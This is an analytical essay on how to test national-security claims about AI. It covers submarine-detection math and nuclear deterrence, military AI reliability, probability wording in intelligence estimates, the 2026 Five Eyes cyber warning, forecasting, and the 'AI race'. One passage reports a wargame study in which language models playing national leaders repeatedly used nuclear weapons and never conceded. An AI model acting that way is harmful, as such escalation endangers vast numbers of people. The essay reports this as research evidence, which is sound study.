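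*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes more of the steps. Its argument relies more on cheaper production than on any single invention. If AI can do most of the design and engineering work, military hardware could cost about a tenth as much to develop and make by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford far more satellites. Some would use radar to look for the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface in certain conditions. Others would use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, to look for submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The threatened country could enlarge its arsenal, but without equally good AI it might pay more for each addition than its rival would pay to counter it.

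Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a different conclusion in a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and explained it on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They accepted that AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites and notice faint signals that people miss. But radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are getting noisier, and submarines are getting quieter. The other side would also respond, for example by jamming signals or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Neither measure requires AI as good as the attacker's.

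*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) provides much of the technical support for this view. British and French missile submarines collided in the Atlantic in 2009, which suggests how hard they are to hear even at close range. Stefanick found no public evidence that satellites can reliably track a submarine moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean.

Pimpale and Stefanick disagree most directly about drones. A drone has too little energy to follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so it would have to hand over to another one nearby. If drones can call one another over 10 kilometres, Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. A tenfold fall in cost might make a fleet of that size affordable, but a call loud enough to carry that far underwater would probably alert the submarine. Pimpale expects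 AI to make drones more autonomous, but that would not solve this problem. Pimpale's argument is therefore more convincing about how many sensors a leading country could buy than about whether they could follow a submarine for long.

### A search of a million square kilometres

A simple model shows how much a better sensor would help. When a searcher looks for a submarine that moves about at random, the chance of finding it is

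*P* = 1 − exp(−*Wvt* / *A*).

Here *P* is the probability of finding a given submarine. *W* is the sweep width, the width of the strip of sea in which a passing searcher detects any submarine. The searcher moves at speed *v* for time *t*, and *A* is the area in which the submarine may be. The expression exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

The product *Wvt* is the area the searcher sweeps. If the submarine stayed still and the searcher never covered the same water twice, the chance of finding it would be *Wvt*/*A*. But a moving submarine can slip into water the searcher has already checked. To allow for this, we can divide the search into *n* short steps. The chance of finding the submarine in any one step is *Wvt*/(*nA*), so the chance that it escapes all of them is (1 − *Wvt*/(*nA*))ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−*Wvt*/*A*). Sweeping an area as large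 as the whole patrol area therefore finds the submarine only 63 percent of the time, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes about three times as long.

Suppose 50 searchers, each with a sweep width of 10 kilometres, move at 20 kilometres an hour for 24 hours through a patrol area of 1,000,000 square kilometres. Together they sweep 50 × 10 × 20 × 24 = 240,000 square kilometres, so the chance of finding a given submarine is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21 percent. If AI doubles the sweep width, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−0.48), or about 38 percent.

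The mission, however, was to find all five. If finding one submarine makes it no more or less likely that the searchers find another, the chance of finding all five is *P* multiplied by itself five times:

| Sweep width | Chance of finding a given submarine | Average number found out of five | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 21% | 1.1 | 0.04% |
| 20 km (AI doubles it) | 38% | 1.9 | 0.8% |
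| 100 km | 91% | 4.5 | 62% |
| 160 km | 98% | 4.9 | 90% |

A speaker could truthfully say that AI had made a disarming attack eighteen times as likely to succeed, even though the attack would still fail more than 99 times in 100. The sweep width would have to grow sixteenfold to reach the 90 percent in the example, and anyone defending the example's claim has to justify an improvement that large. The claim isn't absurd, since a tenfold increase would already give the attacker better than even odds.

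Stefanick estimated how long a slower search would take in the seas where Russian or Chinese missile submarines probably patrol, an area of about 3 million square kilometres for each country. Ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines, travelling at 10 kilometres an hour to keep quiet, with a sweep width of 20 kilometres. They would need 63 days to find all five if the missile submarines stayed still. If the missile submarines kept moving, it would take about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, which implies only about a 77 percent chance of finding all five. These estimates are optimistic because Stefanick assumed that the searchers know which part of the sea each submarine patrols, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

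### Assumptions that could overturn the result

Multiplying the chances assumes that the detections are independent. They may not be, since submarines of one class share the same hull and machinery, and a method that exposes one could expose the others. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new method works against the whole class. If it works, it finds each submarine 95 percent of the time, and if it fails, 3 percent of the time. The chance of finding a given submarine is still about 21 percent, but the chance of finding all five is about 15 percent instead of 0.04 percent. Better processing of data that a country already collects might have this effect. Winter-Levy pointed out that a rival may not notice such an advance, whereas it would notice many new sensors in the ocean and could start on countermeasures.

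Geography can also make the search area much smaller. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and partly because they had to pass through chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy could "know exactly where they were", in port or at sea. In the example above, confining the submarines to 100,000 square kilometres has the same effect as increasing the sweep width tenfold, and gives a 62 percent chance of finding all five. American submarines, by contrast, can sail directly into tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Anyone making a claim about "missile submarines" therefore has to specify which country's submarines they mean.

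The formula doesn't apply if a hunter follows each submarine from the moment it leaves port. The mission then depends on how reliably the hunters can keep up. If each has a 98 percent chance of success, the chance of following all five submarines is about 90 percent. Stefanick doubts that the United States could do this again, because Russian and Chinese submarines have become much quieter. A hunter that only listens can also tell the direction of a sound but not its distance, so it must outmanoeuvre its target without making noise. A missile submarine can also lead its pursuer past seabed sensors to where the missile submarine's own side has forces waiting.

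Other simplifications in the model favour the attacker. A submarine found in the second hour can be 200 kilometres away by the end of the day unless somebody follows it, and sinking it immediately would warn the others. The searchers also have to deal with false alarms. A sensor network may have to decide a million times an hour whether it has heard a submarine or only noise. If it wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000 decisions, its operators receive 240 false reports a day while they look for five real submarines. Making the software less sensitive reduces the number of false reports but causes it to miss more real submarines.

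The opponent's adaptation is harder to put into a formula, but Stefanick offers a useful start. When an attack submarine searches for missile submarines near an enemy's coast, the enemy uses sensors to search for it. If the attack submarine finds missile submarines at an average rate *b*, and the sensors find it at an average rate *a*, it finds a target before being found with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is three times *b*, that probability is 25 percent. If AI doubles only *b*, the probability rises to 40 percent, but if AI doubles both rates, it stays at 25 percent. The probability depends on the ratio of the two rates, and Stefanick expects defenders to benefit sooner because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home.

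AI may help with deception as well. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so help to preserve deterrence. If he is right, an analyst who models AI as helping only the searcher has assumed the conclusion.

### Why one surviving submarine matters

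Winter-Levy estimated that a single missile submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation therefore fails if it finds only four submarines out of five. The attacker would also have to destroy the enemy's land-based missiles, including any on moving trucks, and could never test the whole plan beforehand.

Experts disagree about whether the attacker needs complete success. Many scholars hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons got through, the damage to the United States would be so terrible that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By the scholars' standard, doubling the sweep width changes almost nothing, because the chance of finding all five submarines stays below 1 percent. A supporter of damage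 limitation would look at the average number found, which rises from 1.1 to 1.9. Better data about sensors can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns how much damage a government would accept. But both sides can use the same model and say which column of the table matters to them.

The number of submarines at sea matters as much as the sensors. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* warns that if only one American submarine were on patrol, losing it could eliminate the sea-based part of the nuclear force. If a country has one submarine at sea, doubling the sweep width raises the chance of finding it from 21 to 38 percent. With two at sea, the chance of finding both is only 15 percent even after the doubling. A government worried about better sensors can therefore greatly reduce the chance that all its submarines are found by keeping more of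 them on patrol, without waiting for the technical debate to end.

A claim that AI "weakens deterrence" may also be about what governments believe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general John Shanahan warned that a country could become less confident that it can retaliate if enemy AI can reliably locate its missile submarines. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, even before anyone has built the necessary sensors. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, but they also worry about how governments might react. A government that fears for its command system may let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, which makes an accident more likely. A search model can't test claims about such reactions.

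### What wargames add and cannot show

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides under fixed rules, and their decisions can reveal reactions that an analyst did not anticipate. Traditional wargames are slow and expensive, and there have been few real nuclear crises to compare them with. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that simulations with AI could help by testing the same idea in many scenarios.

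*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The crises included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike by the other side.

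In every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had decided. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and notified only the player whose action had changed.

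Claude used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. Someone who counted only the final moves would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 had chosen all-out war.

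GPT-5.2 also seemed to behave differently when it faced a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledged that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. Payne still thought time pressure was the more likely cause, because each model behaved consistently across different stories. That is plausible, but twelve games is a small sample, and playing the same story with and without a deadline would be a better test.

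The experiment shows that some models, given a leader's role under these rules, will threaten and use nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to test any model thoroughly before it advises a government in a crisis. The experiment doesn't show how often human leaders would do the same. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were considerably more aggressive than national-security experts in the same US-China scenario, and argues that simulations are useful only after they are calibrated against what we know of human reasoning. Under these rules, every game also produced a winner, which may have made nuclear escalation look more rewarding than it would be in reality. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested, and they may behave differently.

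The games are even less informative about submarines, since they can't measure how far a sonar reaches. But they could help test the effects of belief. An experimenter could run one crisis many times and tell the players in half of the games that the enemy has probably found their submarines. If those players launched earlier than the others, that would be evidence that the belief is dangerous, at least for players of that kind. Repeating some of the games with experienced officials would show whether people react the same way.

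### Reliability in the stated use

Promises of military advantage must also be linked to a mission. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody can establish a military system's reliability in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular design for particular conditions, and there is no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's high score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can select targets or guide a commander's decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West want armed forces to test a system for its stated use, first through simulations and technical trials and eventually with units in the field, and to keep testing it after deployment.

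In the war in Gaza, Israeli forces used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic than in English. Another program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile-phone data, but didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Errors like these can accumulate. Suppose one system transcribes a call, another identifies the speaker, a third finds the building and a fourth counts the civilians. If each is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and go uncorrected, all four will be right only about 81 percent of the time.

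How reliable a system has to be depends on the harm its failure would do. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate this with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical equipment. At the lowest level, a safety function may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail no more than 0.01 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure, and for 0.01 percent they need about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble the intended use, so success against an old submarine in a calm sea would not count towards a claim about a quiet submarine that uses decoys.

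Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they say that neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the simulated Zero Energy network is evidence against that claim. But an enemy in war tries to create situations that mislead the model, and success on a new problem doesn't show that the model can withstand those attempts.

Those who want faster adoption reply that delay also causes deaths and may lose wars. US Vice President JD Vance said that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Pruet and colleagues report a more careful version of this argument from experts they interviewed, who thought that officers have to use these systems to understand them and should have places to experiment safely. Pruet and colleagues added that if AI does speed up military science, keeping to plans from a slower age may look cautious but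 is not.

Many supporters of adoption would also compare a system with the people who do the work now. If tired analysts misidentify one vehicle in ten and the software one in twenty, waiting until the software is nearly perfect means accepting twice as many mistakes in the meantime. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection has some force, because a thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand analysts rarely do. That is a reason to examine how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are, but evaluators still need a baseline.

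The case for adopting AI quickly is much stronger for some uses than for others. A navy could start running new detection software alongside its present methods tomorrow, record what each finds, and give the software no influence over weapons. Mistakes would do little harm, and the records would supply the evidence that Khlaaf and Myers West ask for. An army that lets untested software choose targets also gains experience quickly, but the errors it learns from may kill other people. Anyone who justifies that by the danger of falling behind should be able to name the mission that would fail without the software and say how much more often it would succeed with it.

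## Stating how likely the outcome is and by when

Even a claim that names its system, capability, actor and mission needs a probability and a deadline before anyone can check it. A warning that AI "could" let a hostile state black out a city is consistent with both a blackout and no blackout, so neither outcome would prove it wrong. "May" has the same defect. "Serious risk" is even less clear because it mixes the chance of an event with the damage it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a national blackout and an even chance of a week of disruption at one hospital might both be serious risks, but they require different precautions.

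### Sherman Kent and "serious possibility"

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American intelligence officer Sherman Kent described how such a phrase misled the US government. In March 1951 the intelligence agencies jointly wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

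Kent proposed tying a few expressions to ranges of odds. "Probable", for instance, would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility". He also noticed that "could" has two meanings. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean that they have the ability to develop it, or that there is some chance they will. Claims about AI often switch between these meanings, although an evaluation of a model can establish only the ability.

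Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that he was giving language a false precision. They also pointed out, and Kent admitted, that many readers would ignore the definitions however carefully writers followed them. At about the same time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. Kent's scheme also had a problem with unlikely dangers, because a 30 percent chance of an attack is alarming but "improbable" makes it sound negligible. Writing the number next to the word solves most of these problems.

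### The scale in Directive 203

American intelligence agencies now have an official scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), allows analysts to choose from two sets of terms:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
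| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive also tells analysts to make the timing and nature of the outcome clear, so that someone can later check whether they were right.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event happens, while confidence describes how good the basis for that estimate is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst might judge it likely that a criminal group has a particular AI model but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids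 analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

When an analyst puts the odds of an outcome at even, the analyst's confidence in that estimate matters to a policymaker. If confidence is low, another month of investigation may change the estimate a great deal, so waiting could be worthwhile. If confidence is high, more investigation will probably not help, and the government needs a policy that works whether or not the outcome occurs.

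A writer in The Cipher Brief who had written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments called the scale restrictive and said that only a tiny percentage of those assessments used it, so "likely" in an official document may not always mean 55 to 80 percent. But the same writer called analysts "quite unlikely" to use the scale and added in brackets that this meant less than 30 percent of the time, a clarification that takes a few words and no special training.

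### What rounding costs

Some critics of numerical estimates think world politics is too complicated for anyone to tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent one. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The questions came from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency and included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

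They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Friedman and colleagues then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into, and calculated how much worse the scores became:

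| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in Directive 203 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Three, as in low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two, as in "we assess" or its opposite | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

Superforecasters, the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters in each year, lost the most accuracy from rounding into broad categories because much of their skill lay in distinguishing nearly certain events from probable ones. Suppose a forecaster says 98 percent on many questions and is right 98 percent of the time. Their average score is about 0.020, where lower is better. Rounding to three categories turns each forecast into 83 percent and roughly doubles the average score to 0.041.

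Friedman and colleagues found that even the official seven-category scale consistently loses accuracy, but the average loss is very small if an analyst uses the categories properly. The evidence is much stronger against statements that offer only a confidence level, or only "we assess". "Could" is worse than either, because a listener can't even tell from it whether the event is more likely than not.

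The study probably understates the harm vague language does in practice, because it assumes the reader knows exactly what range each word covers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were favourable.

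The results apply less well to distant events. Forecasters answered on average 76 days before the question closed, while many claims about AI look years ahead, and these data don't show whether fine distinctions would still be useful over that span. The forecasters were also volunteers, but the ability to make fine distinctions seems fairly common among people who try. Education and skill with numbers made little difference to it, and an hour of training in probability helped.

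### Breaking a claim into links

It is hard to judge the probability of a long story all at once. Take the claim that by the end of 2027 criminals with an open-weight model will put a large hospital group's computers out of action for more than a week. An analyst can divide it into links, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. By June 2027 somebody releases an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.
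2. Given that, a criminal group gets the model working without its safeguards.
3. Given that, the group uses it to attack a large hospital group before the end of 2027.
4. Given that, the attack disables the systems the hospitals depend on.
5. Given that, the hospitals need more than a week to restore them.

If *L*₁ to *L*₅ are the links and the vertical bar means "given", the probability of the whole chain is

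*P*(*L*₁) × *P*(*L*₂ | *L*₁) × *P*(*L*₃ | *L*₁, *L*₂) × … × *P*(*L*₅ | *L*₁, …, *L*₄).

Suppose an expert calls each of the five links in the chain "likely", which Directive 203 defines as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The probability of the whole chain is then between 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent, and 0.80⁵, or about 33 percent. On the same scale, that is "very unlikely" or "unlikely", but a listener who hears "likely" five times may well conclude that the attack is likely too.

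The links also show which part of the chain a policy would affect. A limit on releasing models affects the first link, while good backups make the last one less likely, whoever the attacker is. Two people who disagree about the overall probability can find out which link they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

But the method can easily produce a number that is too low. The chain describes only one route to the outcome, and the chance of reaching the outcome by any route is higher. Criminals might steal a closed model instead, or manage with a weaker one. People also tend to judge a later link as they would today, instead of assuming that the earlier links have come true. If a gang already has a working model of that quality and has chosen to attack hospitals with it, the attack is more likely to succeed than one by an average gang now.

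These errors can be large. If every link is given 65 percent, the total is about 12 percent. If the correct figure for the last three links is 90 percent each, the total rises to 31 percent. If there is also a separate, independent route with a 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 41 percent. The number of links is also partly a choice, so someone who wants to make a danger look remote can keep dividing it into smaller steps. Ten links that all sound "likely" give a total between 0.3 and 11 percent.

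As a precaution, the analyst should estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly before breaking it into steps. If the direct estimate is 40 percent and multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 12 percent, the analyst should look for other ways the outcome could happen and reconsider the later steps before deciding which figure to trust. Sometimes the direct estimate is wrong because a vivid story seemed more probable than its parts.

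### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI models able to launch attacks that "could overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses" were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

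In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies expected frontier models to exceed "current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They named no model and gave no probability, final date or measure of what counts as a transformation. They also did not say whose expectations they meant, so it would be hard to show that a model had exceeded them.

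Other journalists supplied the missing details differently. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that models would outsmart current cybersecurity know-how within months. CyberScoop interpreted "months" as the time until the public could get hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5, which it reported the agencies expected "within the year". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported that attackers could use powerful models within months, although the agencies had written in the same statement that adversaries were already using AI.

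The agencies could have attached questions like these to their statement, each with a probability and a deadline of December 5, 2026:

| What the warning may have meant | Question | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Models will outclass ordinary defences | Will Britain's AI Security Institute report that a model took over a simulated company network, without human help and with no weak route planted for it? | Yes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did so, though no security team was watching the network. |
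| Strong hacking models will reach the public | Will a published test show that an open-weight model builds complete attacks without human help? | Yes. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, reported this about GLM-5.3. |
| Attackers will overwhelm real defences | Will Britain's National Cyber Security Centre report that attackers used AI to exploit a new kind of weakness? | No. It reported a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks, but through familiar kinds of weakness. |

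On this evidence, the agencies were about right on what models would be able to do, and the worst interpretation of their warning had not come true. But the last answer depends on the wording. A question about whether AI would help someone break into a major bank might have had a different answer, given the reported breaches of South Korean financial institutions with a DeepSeek-based tool. Such questions are also much easier to write in December than in June, so forecasters have to fix the wording beforehand.

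Nobody can score the agencies, because they gave no probabilities. A forecaster who had answered the three questions in June with 90, 70 and 40 percent would have an average Brier score of 0.087, much better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck, but an agency that issued several warnings a year with probabilities like these would soon have a record that others could judge.

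The vagueness did little harm to the agencies' main advice, which was to install security updates faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported ones and rehearse for a breach. The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new, and it makes sense under every interpretation in the table. The statement is much less useful for deciding what governments should do. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, quotes a complaint in the Financial Times that the agencies had not made clear how Western governments were making their countries safer. Anyone citing the warning to support that month's restrictions on Anthropic's models would need to know which models the agencies feared, and whether "months" meant three or eighteen.

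### A forecast with dates but no mission

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is far more definite about dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then employ the best human researchers in the world. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, so they can't be scored fairly if governments or companies do.

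Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own detailed model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate may be too high, but Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed their model, and they had not yet worked out which part was wrong. A forecast built from many explicit assumptions can therefore be far too low even when its builders want it to be accurate.

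The group has also checked its earlier predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with a scenario they had helped to write and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Forecasters who grade themselves may be lenient, but anyone can repeat the comparison because the predictions had numbers and dates.

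The November forecast gives a capability and a date, but it isn't a complete national-security claim because it doesn't say which state would use the new AI, against whom or for what mission. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the methods for training such a system, which names an actor but no mission. A claim that the first country to build it would gain a sudden strategic advantage needs several more steps in the argument, each with its own probability. The dates are still useful to a government. If a safeguard takes a year to build and would be needed once such systems exist, a chance of 35 percent or more that they arrive before 2028 is a good reason to start now.

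### What forecasting tournaments can test

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions with probabilities, and the organisers score them when the answers become known. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, recommended these tournaments as a remedy for vague predictions, because entrants must give a probability rather than say that something "could" happen. After enough questions, the scores show who is consistently accurate and whether methods such as training or teamwork improve forecasts.

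The forecasting platform Metaculus has used tournaments to compare people with AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 94 percent of the time, so the result was effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by about 20 a year before that. The tie depended on using the best bots, as a team of all 274 scored about 12 points below the professionals. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot.

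These results mean that good estimates now take less work to get. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster a week. De Neufville works with a company that sells such forecasts, but Wilson's figures support the view that the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

They don't show that either group can predict a war in 2035. Tournaments mostly use questions that close within months, and a good record on those is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting rare events many years away. An event that happens once in a generation also gives the organisers almost nothing to score. De Neufville added that a single probability seldom tells a decision-maker what to do. An official also needs to know why the event is likely and what would make it less so.

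A government can use conditional questions to estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk. For example, it could ask how likely an attack on hospitals is if it pays for better backups, and how likely if it doesn't, then compare the two probabilities. The organisers can score only the forecast for the choice the government makes, so the other remains untested. They could also start with the first link in the hospital claim, which is whether somebody has released an open-weight model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on the same hacking tests, because everyone will know the answer by June 2027.

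## Testing the claim that a country must win the AI race

Many politicians and companies respond to forecasts of rapid AI progress by saying that their country must achieve it first. Announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". A technology lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026) collects these and similar statements.

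None of the three said what the United States would have if it won, how far ahead it needed to be, or what China could do to it if it didn't win. Cruz gave no estimate of how long European-style rules would delay a company. The lobbyist named a cause of delay, but a two-week delay would justify different laws from a two-year delay. Schumer listed economic, military, scientific and educational decline together, although a country could suffer one without the others.

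### Five races

"The AI race" can mean at least five contests:

| Race | What winning would be | How to measure a lead | Policy it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Having the highest-scoring model on stated tests at a stated date | Difference in score, or the months a rival takes to match it | Protection against theft and copying, research funding |
| Most computing power | Being able to run more AI of a given quality than any rival | Working AI chips, adjusted for speed, and the electricity to run them | Power stations, data centres, faster building permits |
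| Widest economic use | Gaining more output from AI across the whole economy | Share of work done with AI, and the resulting productivity | Training, help for small firms, clear rules on liability |
| Military use | Having units that perform a named mission better with AI than the rival's units do | Field trials and exercises against an opponent | Faster purchasing, test sites, training for officers |
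| First superintelligence | Being first to build AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, and keeping control of it | How much AI speeds up AI research in each country | Secure data centres, agreements with inspection, or a state crash programme |

A country can lead in one AI race and trail in another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reported that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. But *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) pointed out that America has three leading developers while China has dozens of strong ones, each good enough to change the economics of AI. If ordinary businesses mostly need cheap, adequate models, Chinese firms could use more AI than American ones even though the best model is American.

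Counting chips doesn't fully measure computing power either. Pruet and colleagues suggested tracking how much model output of a given quality a country can produce continuously, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country whose chips belong to many private companies might have more chips than its rival but be slower to use them in a crisis.

Evidence about one AI race often doesn't support a policy in another. For example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth predicted a race in military AI in which "speed wins" and ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various systems. His prediction is not a reason to stop states from regulating chatbots, because blocking those regulations would not get software to a submarine crew any sooner.

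### How far ahead the best American model is

The lead in models is the easiest to measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. Dividing a gap by that pace converts it into time:

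gap in months = 12 × (gap in points) / 14.

A gap of 7 points is therefore about six months.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 157.3. The 5.2-point difference corresponds to about four and a half months. The release dates show a similar gap, since GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score above 157.3, came out a little over four months before Kimi K3. Both scores are estimates, and if their errors are independent, Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals imply a gap of roughly 1 to 9 points, or one to eight months. Both countries have released newer models since the summer, so these figures don't describe the gap in December.

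The gap between American and Chinese models has been fairly stable. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Converting points to months also depends on the assumed pace of progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, and OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone who quotes a gap in months should therefore say how they calculated it.

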